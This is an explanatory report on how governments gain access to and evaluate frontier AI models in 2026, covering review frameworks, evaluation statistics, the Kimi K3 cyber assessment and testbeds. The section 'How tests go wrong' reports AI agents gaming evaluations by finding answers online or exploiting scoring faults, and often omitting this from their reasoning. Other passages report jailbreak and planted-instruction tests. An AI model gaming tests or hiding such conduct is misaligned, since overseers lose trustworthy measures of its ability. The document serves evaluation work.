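No developer appears to have publicly identified a model as having gone through the finished process. The known government reviews came before the process was finished. They covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said in July it had shared before release. OpenAI's Astra is an obvious candidate to have gone through the finished process, since it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk and came out around the start of September. By then, sources told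 Axios, companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source described the definition of a frontier model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, since smaller ones can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a good case for hiding the benchmark, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to instructions on whom to contact or how officials protect a company's secrets.

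### When a developer refuses

Of the three, only the European Union has a legal power designed to get testers access. When the Commission requests access to a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must state its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that fails to provide access.

The act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the general threshold in Order 14110. But the act creates no testing window before launch, and its main duties apply only to models that a developer puts on the European market. If a developer kept a model out of Europe, the Commission would have little to enforce, but attackers could still use the model from elsewhere against European hospitals and banks.

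The United Kingdom has no such power. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners, all of them American organisations. It reportedly did not give access to UK AISI, which had tested Mythos 5 before its release. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI could not buy access as it could with a public product, and it missed the period when its findings could most easily have changed the safeguards.

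It is unclear whether Washington asked Anthropic to hold the model back from Britain. Either way, a foreign institute's access depends on the developer's goodwill and on American policy. Some European lawmakers had already recognised this after the June controls, and called Washington's ability to cut off models a "kill switch", Sobhan reported.

| Route | What it gives testers | What the government can do if a developer refuses |
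|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Whatever the developer agreed to share | Test the public version, if there is one |
| Order 14409 framework | Up to 30 days with a covered model | Nothing under the order itself |
| US export controls | No right of access | Restrict who can use the model, which may force it off the market |
| EU AI Act | Documents, interface access and source code | Fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model |
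| UK AISI's agreements | Whatever the developer agreed to share | Test the public version, if there is one |

Export controls are a poor substitute for a right of access. They harm everyone who uses the model, and officials learn nothing from them about what it can do. But the controls are quick, and the possibility of another order gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate.

### Time, delay and leaks

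A month is a short time for a tester to learn a new system, draw out its full ability and then attack its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service lists an insufficient review period among the ways the voluntary approach could leave gaps. A near-final version is useful to test because it is close to what the public will get, and an early version may behave differently. But if testers find a serious flaw three weeks before launch, the developer must choose between a rushed repair and an expensive delay.

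Access during development would help testers more than a longer window before release. When CAISI and UK AISI received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, they could prepare tests on one version and rerun them on the next. Testers could then use the final month to confirm results. If companies start to treat the 30-day window as all the access they have to give the government, the framework could leave testers with less time than the older agreements did.

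The window need not delay a release by the full 30 days, because government testers can work while the developer finishes its own checks. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 delayed its public launch until 13 days after the limited preview began. The interruption to Fable 5 lasted longer, and probably did more damage because customers had already started using it. On this limited evidence, companies are more likely to be harmed by sudden decisions than by a scheduled review.

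Leaks are a more serious risk because a stolen model can't be recovered. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would make those systems a target. Access through an interface limits this risk because the weights stay with the company. Installing a stripped model in a government facility creates a second place to steal it from, although a classified facility may well be more secure than the developer's own. Testers should take a copy only when they can't run the tests through the company's systems.

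Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray points out that their own governments may object if they submit models to the NSA, an American signals intelligence agency. Submitting a model also gives the NSA a look at technology that its foreign counterparts may be using.

### How voluntary is it?

The order's section on frontier models cannot be read as creating a licensing requirement, under the order's own terms, and the White House insists that companies decide when to release their models. Lawyers were sceptical from the start. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggested that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement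 a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan.

That goes too far for the framework alone, since a company can still launch a model without permission and the order provides no penalty. It is more accurate for the framework and the export controls together. The administration used the controls ten days after signing the order, and Lutnick's letter maintained the threat. A large American developer that wants government contracts and foreign customers now takes a risk by declining a review, one that is hard to estimate and could be very expensive.

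Pressure gets testers access, but a developer under threat may hand over the model and volunteer nothing else. Testers depend heavily on what developers volunteer, such as versions with the safeguards removed and knowledge of where the safeguards are weak. Anthropic itself has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process. A published legal duty to provide access, with limits on what officials may do with it, would be formally more coercive than the current framework. But companies would probably trust it more, because they would know in advance what the government could ask for and what would happen if they refused.

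## Building the tests and running an evaluation

Once testers have access to a model, they need tasks to run on it and a sound way to interpret the scores. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers most of this process, but only for existing tests that software can score automatically. The hardest tests now involve agents, which plan and act over many steps.

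### From a question to a score

Evaluators first choose the risk or use to measure. For dangerous capabilities, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Evaluators then have to name the attacker, the harm and the obstacle the model would remove. A model that correctly repeats a chemistry textbook may add almost nothing. For the ministry's housing-benefit chatbot, evaluators might measure how often it turns down people who qualify.

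Evaluators can write their own tasks or take them from an existing benchmark. A public benchmark lets them compare their results with other people's, but they should read some of the questions before trusting its description. Writing tasks takes time and experts, but evaluators can keep the new tasks private.

NIST's new testbed is meant to keep tasks from developers. Evaluators also have to set aside some data that they don't look at while they adjust the prompts. The International Network suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With a thousand old claims, the ministry might look at 5, tune on 750 and keep 245 for the final score. If the chatbot got 85 per cent of those 245 right, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and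 the ministry would probably do better to tune on 200 claims and score the chatbot on 795, which would cut the margin to about 2.5 points.

Evaluators use the tuning data to elicit the model's ability. When they test agents, they must also limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) each run can use. Raising that limit changes the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026).

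A model may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly and then have to decide what counts as success. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts has an average score of 10 per cent, but a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The average suits the benefits chatbot, because a claimant normally gets one decision. For a hacking test, the chance of at least one success is often more relevant, because an attacker can try again.

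A simple program can score answers that are plainly right or wrong. For essays or plans, evaluators often use another language model as the judge, with a scoring guide written by experts. They should check a sample of its scores against human judgement, because a consistent bias in the judge will skew every model's score in the same direction.

Evaluators should report a result with a range of uncertainty and a baseline. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, tested models on 408 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4 per cent, which is easier to interpret beside the human experts' score of 43.3 per cent. But this comparison covers only knowledge, and doesn't show that a novice with the model could do more in a laboratory than a novice with a search engine.

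### The public tools

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools a model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, can run an agent's code in an isolated environment, scores the results and saves a log. Another team can repeat the test with the same code and settings, which is hard when every institute writes its own software.

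CAISI used Inspect to run its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and outside researchers used it for the chemistry questions above. UK AISI has added a collection of ready-made tests, a tool called Scout for searching transcripts and, in October 2026, Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long run.

Another addition, optstop, is meant to reduce the cost of repeated runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, so they keep paying for tasks whose results are already clear. According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, optstop tracks the range of plausible scores for each task and each group of tasks. It stops the runs when a range is narrow enough or no longer changing, and otherwise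 lets them continue to the planned total. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for.

In UK AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57 and 97 per cent of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. Those trials used public benchmarks of fairly short questions, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. The savings would be most useful on agent tests that take hours, but evaluators often plan only ten runs of those, which leaves much less to cut. Cautious users can first run the full test and have optstop record what it would have skipped.

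Singapore's Project Moonshot, which dates from 2024, combines benchmarks with red-teaming for organisations that build applications on language models. It is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. The International Network's guide recommends Project Moonshot and Inspect as examples of evaluation software, so Project Moonshot was still a current tool in July 2026.

NIST released Dioptra in July 2024, at the 270-day deadline in Order 14110. It measures how much different kinds of attack reduce a machine-learning model's performance, and records each experiment so that others can repeat it. It grew out of testing systems such as image classifiers, so it has a narrower use than Inspect. There is also less public evidence that government testers use it now. CAISI chose Inspect for agent tests, which suggests that Dioptra did not become the common platform for testing frontier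 models.

NIST's ARIA, also from 2024, is a testing programme rather than software. It examines an AI application at three levels: model tests, red-teaming, and field tests in which people use it under realistic conditions. This makes ARIA the closest of these efforts to what the ministry needs, since a chatbot can answer correctly and still confuse claimants. ARIA is still active, and one of the NIST consortium's task groups is building a toolkit for it.

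### DeepSeek and Kimi K2

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models show how its methods have developed. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

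CAISI also tested security by trying a common jailbreaking technique on the models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. These results would matter to a ministry choosing a model even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

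CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in December and found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Evaluators who tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that used private tests and found the model about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones on which the model did badly. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model correctly.

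On SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 points (74 per cent to 79). On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it trailed by 16 (44 to 60). We would expect a wider gap on the private test if DeepSeek had trained on material close to the public questions. But PortBench also tests a different and apparently harder skill, so the wider gap does not prove that it did.

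CAISI combined its benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method from the study of exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has a 50 per cent chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's predicted success rate is 93 per cent.

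A single scale makes it easy to say how many months one country is behind another, but it depends on the same tasks being hard for all models. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 14 points lower on the cyber benchmark. For an official worried about hacking, the cyber score is much more useful than the overall lag.

### Kimi K3, worked through

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well the model could carry out cyber attacks and published their results within a week, on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared it with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills.

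The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for partial progress, and the most serious outcome is a full exploit, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens.

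The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
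| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best | Not given |

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent through partial credit, without completing a single full exploit. For a defender, the difference between 0 and 20 full exploits matters much more than the difference in percentages, which might suggest that Kimi K3 was a bit less than half as capable as the American models. The difference in full exploits is also unlikely to be luck. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, a model with a true success rate above about 9 per cent would be unlikely to score zero.

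The single completed network attack is much weaker evidence about how often Kimi K3 can do it. With one success in ten attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 0.3 to 45 per cent. At the lower rate, ten attempts would produce one or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper rate, they would produce one or none equally rarely. This assumes that the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions.

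An attacker with ten tries would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one success at the bottom of that range, and would almost certainly succeed at the top. The test therefore showed that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but gave little information about how reliably. The results do support the claim that the best American model, with seven completions, was more reliable, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. For the gap between Kimi K3 and the model with six completions, the figure is about 6 per cent.

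More attempts would narrow the range. Ten successes in 100 would give an interval of about 5 to 18 per cent. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a run of this test cost about $85 for two of Anthropic's older models, so 100 runs would cost $8,500. That is small compared with the salary of the person who reads the results, but a one-week deadline may leave no time for the extra runs.

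The simulated network also differs from a real one in that it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a guaranteed path through it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the result doesn't show how reliably the model could attack corporate networks.

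Critics of the assessment argued that the testers had not drawn out Kimi K3's full ability, because the model uses many tokens and may have hit the limit while still making progress. UK AISI had given such criticism some support by acknowledging that its set-up probably slightly understated open models' abilities, because it had not tuned its tests to them. But it was writing about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, before it had tested Kimi K3 in the same way.

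The criticism is plausible, especially given UK AISI's own evidence that token limits lower scores. Better elicitation might well have moved Kimi K3 beyond step 17, but only a very large improvement would have closed the gap in full exploits. The finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leaders is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how far. UK AISI and CAISI also ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its overall cyber scale using ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test the model again once its weights were public.

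Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's own benchmarks had shown Kimi K3 mostly beating Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both sets of results could be right, because the company compared general ability and the governments compared hacking. Governments therefore have good reason to run their own tests on the risks they care about, even when a developer reports its figures honestly.

### DualChem, a benchmark built with a vendor

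Scale AI released DualChem in October 2026 under its research agreement with CAISI. It has 600 questions about dual-use chemistry, which is knowledge that could help to make either a useful material or a harmful one. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which models can learn to refuse, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous, as real ones often are. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

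Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Models generally got about 50 per cent right, and the best got about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop. The models' ratings of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

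That last finding is the most useful to a government, because it points to a weakness in safeguards that developers can work on. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because Scale said it wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, and a model's score on 600 questions doesn't measure that. Measuring it would require a trial comparing novices who used the model with novices who used only ordinary sources.

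Scale has a commercial interest in what the government decides to measure. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. A company that writes a test knows the answers and could favour a client or an investor without leaving much trace in the scores, though none of this shows that anyone biased the questions.

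The government can reduce this risk without writing every question itself. CAISI could keep some questions hidden from Scale, have other experts check the answer key, and run the models on its own computers.

Scale says it has withheld the DualChem data so that models cannot be trained on it. But anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's servers sends the developer the questions. Unless the developer has promised not to keep them, the questions become a little less secret with each model tested.

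### How tests go wrong

Contamination can happen before a test, when a developer trains a model on the questions, or during it, when an agent finds the answers. CAISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had found answers during a test or exploited faults in the scoring. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that these shortcuts produced a successful result in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. On an internal CAISI cyber test, the figure was 4.8 per cent.

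Those rates are small on average but can still distort a comparison, because the behaviour varies between models. On Cybench's 40 tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used an answer from the internet, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it checked. Blocking internet access prevents this but also removes a tool that a real user would have.

Evaluators can test whether models cheat by giving them tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so models could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST, and more capable models generally did so more often.

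UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined in the institute's cyber tests tried to break the rules at times, but the rate did not rise steadily with ability. GPT-5.4 tried to break the rules in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The different results may reflect how developers trained each model as much as how capable it was.

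An evaluator who scores only an agent's final answer will count a successful shortcut as skill. Asking the agent what it did helps little. When UK AISI asked, models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts, usually with another AI model flagging suspicious passages. NIST found that this review works better when the reviewing model has the intended solution, though storing solutions in more places increases the risk of a leak.

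UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish, and they know of no successful cheat in those results. This is reassuring about obvious cheating, but it can't rule out shortcuts that the reviewers failed to recognise, which will become harder to spot as models improve.

Reading transcripts also guards against underestimating an agent's ability. If a run fails because a tool crashed or the agent misread the instructions, the score is a poor measure of its ability. Warning signs include a score well below the developer's own, runs that end at the token limit, and large gains from small changes to the prompt.

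Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, all seven models scored between 85.5 and 90.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but between 16.7 and 73.5 per cent on Cybench. MMLU-Pro had become saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate strong models from one another. A saturated test can still show that a cheaper model has reached an old standard.

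Sometimes scores hit a ceiling because the test itself is flawed. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after it found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited, according to R&D World. CAISI also used that benchmark in April 2026, though it was only one of nine. Governments have to budget for replacing tests as well as building them, and each replacement breaks the series of results they use to track progress.

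### Testing together

The International Network has used joint exercises to find and reduce differences in how its members run the same test. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 in areas including general knowledge and performance in several languages.

An exercise published in July 2025 extended the testing to agents. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, and the tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). These exercises are meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models. In the Kimi K3 assessment, by contrast, two members published a joint finding about a particular model.

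In February 2026 the Network listed eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should set clear objectives, check the quality of their results, state uncertainty and consider different languages. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. Without a common template, it is hard to tell whether two institutes measured the same thing.

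By July three members had offered answers to questions left over from February, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole AI system. It recommended realistic environments, and measures of how a system reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness about methods as possible, while keeping back dangerous details and data that could contaminate later tests.
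- France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

The French advice would help a small institute most, because it gives staff a reason to drop tests that couldn't change anyone's decision. But it is risky when testing for dangerous capabilities, because light tests are the most likely to miss an ability that appears only with careful elicitation. Evaluators should not treat a negative result from a light test as conclusive.

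The Network's July guide doesn't cover red-teaming, human trials or the interpretation of results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Both main tests of Kimi K3 were agent tests, so the Network's members share practical experience of the work that most concerns security officials, but they have no full joint guidance on it. They plan to give agents particular attention next.

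## Building testbeds

Testing an agent requires a place where it can act without harming anyone, such as the simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked. Other tests require data that no developer has seen, or a working farm or factory. Governments pay for all of these testbeds, which differ mainly in what the tester can change.

### Five kinds of testbed

| Kind | What stays fixed | What the tester changes | Who uses it, and how secret it is |
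|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | The program | The chips, memory and connections that run it | Laboratories, chip makers and academics, on separate open, controlled and classified machines |
| Held-back data | The data, task and scoring rule | The model | Developers and owners of data; data and models are protected, scores are public |
| Simulated workplace or power grid | The simulated site, in most tests | The model, its instructions and tools, or the attack on it | Utilities, their suppliers and laboratories, by arrangement |
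| Real facility | The site and its working conditions | The product | Companies with a nearly finished product; commercial work |
| Legal sandbox | The terms agreed with a regulator | The design of the system and its safeguards | Companies that want advice on the law; the regulator sees their work |

A test can only support conclusions about what the tester changed. If an engineer runs the same model on two chips, the results show which chip is faster or uses less power, but not whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The ministry's simulated workplace, a copy of its benefits system filled with invented claimants, would show how the chatbot handles new instructions or a new form, but not whether the ministry is allowed to use it.

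### Chips and red-teaming at the Energy Department

Seven national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, according to the US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The testbeds range from single processors to systems of several hundred linked computers, and most are for trying out new hardware. The department has tested Cerebras processors, which are the largest in the world, and Groq chips that run trained models quickly. Sandia National Laboratories has a board of 48 chips that imitate the way neurons work. No single design suits all the laboratories' work, so researchers compare the speed and energy use of several. They use the results to prepare for the department's larger machines.

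Laboratory staff also use the testbeds to red-team AI models. The machines suit this work because they are powerful and can hold sensitive data. The department runs separate systems for open science, for classified data, and for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must be protected by its holders. Questions about warheads belong on the classified systems. The department lends its testbeds to several other agencies and works with them on tests for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks.

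Some of the testbeds support research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it. If they become fast enough for large models, a developer might let a laboratory test a model without revealing its weights.

The testbeds' mixed uses matter when judging whether the department met its duty under Order 14110, which required a plan for testbeds that could assess dangerous capabilities in AI models. Having testbeds at seven laboratories does not show that it did, because the department had been building such machines for decades and most of their work has little to do with those dangers. However, the order told the department to use existing solutions where it could, so a chip testbed that staff also used for red-teaming could reasonably count. A fair tally would include only the machines on which staff had tested models for the threats in the order, and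 the department's figure of seven does not separate these from the rest. The figure may also be out of date, since the same account still calls CAISI the AI Safety Institute, a name that Commerce dropped in June 2025.

### Mjölnir: attacking a model before someone else does

Two newer testbeds at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California are plainly for testing AI models. The laboratory built both with the Energy Department's office for cybersecurity and emergency response, known as CESER.

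The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026 and evaluates models that help plan and run the power grid. Users upload a model and choose from a set of attacks. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs when something fails, according to the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Because every model faces the same attacks, users can see which is most robust and by how much. The department expects users to include utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and research institutions.

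Suppose a utility has to choose between two models that forecast the next day's electricity demand. (All the numbers in this example and the next two are invented.) With accurate weather data, model A is wrong by 2 per cent on average and model B by 3 per cent. The tester then changes the temperature readings by up to one degree, choosing the changes that increase the error most. Model A's error rises to 11 per cent and model B's to 4 per cent. If the utility can't guard its weather sensors, it should probably choose B.

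The tester can also check for leaks by trying to tell from a model's answers whether a particular factory's records were in its training data. If half the factories on the tester's list were in the data, random guesses would be right about 50 per cent of the time. If the tester is right 52 per cent of the time with B and 75 per cent with A, then A leaks much more.

These comparisons cover only the attacks the tester tried. A supplier that knows those attacks could train its model to resist them while leaving it vulnerable to others, so the laboratory will have to keep adding new ones.

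### Stormbreaker: changing the set-up and finding the limit

Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, extends Mjölnir to large language models and agents. It covers power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks can mislead here because they vary only the model. An agent's performance also depends on its system instructions, user prompts, any guidance on particular skills, tools, and working environment.

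In what the department calls configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more of these components and measures the effect. For example, if an agent has to find a fault in a simulated substation, the tester might run it 20 times each with a written procedure, with a tool for reading the network diagram, with both, and with neither.

| Faults found in 20 runs | Without the diagram tool | With the diagram tool |
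|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure | 6 | 8 |
| With the procedure | 7 | 17 |

Adding the tool or the procedure alone makes so little difference that it could easily be luck, but adding both almost triples the number of successes. A benchmark that gave every model the tool but no procedure would have made this agent look useless, and a tester who tried the additions only one at a time would have rejected both.

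The drawback is the number of combinations. Six components with three options each give 729 configurations, and testing each one 20 times would take 14,580 runs. UK AISI paid $85 a run on its simulated company network, and at that rate the tests would cost about $1.2 million. Testers therefore have to pick the few combinations that a real operator might use.

In limit discovery, the tester keeps the same task but makes it harder until the model fails. The tester might start with one fault in the substation and add another at each level, with ten runs per level. If the model succeeds in 10, 10, 9, 4 and 0 runs, its success rate drops sharply between three faults and four.

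The useful limit depends on who is asking. An operator who needs the agent to be dependable would look at the first two levels. Even there, an agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten could have a true failure rate of about 26 per cent. The operator would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. If the task were an attack with the same scores, a defender should worry about the fourth level, because an attacker who succeeds 40 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

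Stormbreaker is well suited to both questions, because the department wants operators to use it to study attacks as well as defence. The department's announcements include no results from either testbed, so there is little evidence yet of how much utilities use them.

### NIST's tests on held-back data

AITE, NIST's testbed for unpublished data, tests different models on the same data. Organisations can join as data providers, who learn how well leading models perform a task they choose, or as model providers, who learn how their model compares with others on the same data. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. In the early phases, it will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects from them.

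The housing ministry could in principle submit its thousand old claims and find out which model judges them best, without building a test of its own. But the files contain personal details, so they would be harder to add than pictures of laboratory equipment. The results would also cover only the model, so the ministry would still have to test the whole system.

NIST promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to treat submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information. AITE is therefore unsuitable for classified material, such as questions about warheads, but it could suit unclassified data that an agency cannot publish.

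In the first three tests, the model receives text and images and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each test, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of the only model with published results, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls Example Model 1. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Task | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
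|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | Give the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

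The genome score is the average of two error rates, one for wrongly accepting and one for wrongly rejecting. Random guessing would score about 0.50, so the model's 0.56 was worse than chance, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44.

The quantum score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and an expert's. If NIST averages over the three probabilities, as is usual, a model that always answered "one-third each" would score 0.22 at worst, which would also beat the example model.

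For public safety, NIST combines missed events and false alarms into one score but weights them differently, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. The upper end of the score's interval is more than three times the lower end.

These results show that NIST can run the tests from start to finish and that the first two are hard for at least one model. They provide almost no evidence about the best models of late 2026. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks as long as AITE has so few tests.

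NIST plans to expand in four phases:

1. It adds a very limited number of tests and models while it practises working with outside organisations.
2. It adds a small number more, with a wider range of tasks and ways of scoring them.
3. It takes on a large number of tests and models.
4. It keeps growing and adjusts the programme to new needs.

NIST ultimately aims for a fully automated system with hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the phases. According to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was to begin in August 2026. No results for a second model appear to have followed, so AITE still seems to be in its first phase.

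NIST also plans a leaderboard that names each model and shows its scores with uncertainty. This will help buyers and give publicity to the top-ranked companies, but it may deter developers that expect to rank lower. If many of them stay out, the leaderboard will make the field look better than it is. NIST already intends to include open-source models, and it could reduce this problem by testing open-weight models without waiting for their developers to submit them.

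### Evaluation on the Genesis Mission platform

The US Department of Energy is also preparing to test the AI that its own scientists use. Under the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up science with AI, a team from all 17 national laboratories is building models and agents for fields such as chemistry and materials. The team is also creating open tools and benchmarks for testing them, according to the department's April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The tests are to cover robustness, safety, scientific validity, and whether a model still works on problems unlike those it was trained on.

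Scientific validity is an unusual thing to test. A model may confidently predict the strength of an alloy that could not exist. Laboratories can check such predictions against simulations or experiments, but few other testers can. The team also plans a searchable repository in which a short document, called a "card", describes each model, agent and dataset.

The platform will need to work in open, restricted and classified settings, according to the US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. Scientists could then test a model under the security rules that will apply when it is in use. However, both factsheets describe plans. The people who build the models will also write the tests, which is normal during development, when builders need quick answers. But someone outside the team should also test a model before a laboratory relies on it for anything dangerous.

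### Europe's testing facilities

The European Union pays for testing in real facilities and requires its member states to open legal sandboxes. Both invite companies to try out AI under supervision, but companies use the facilities to find out whether a product works and the sandboxes to find out whether it complies with the AI Act.

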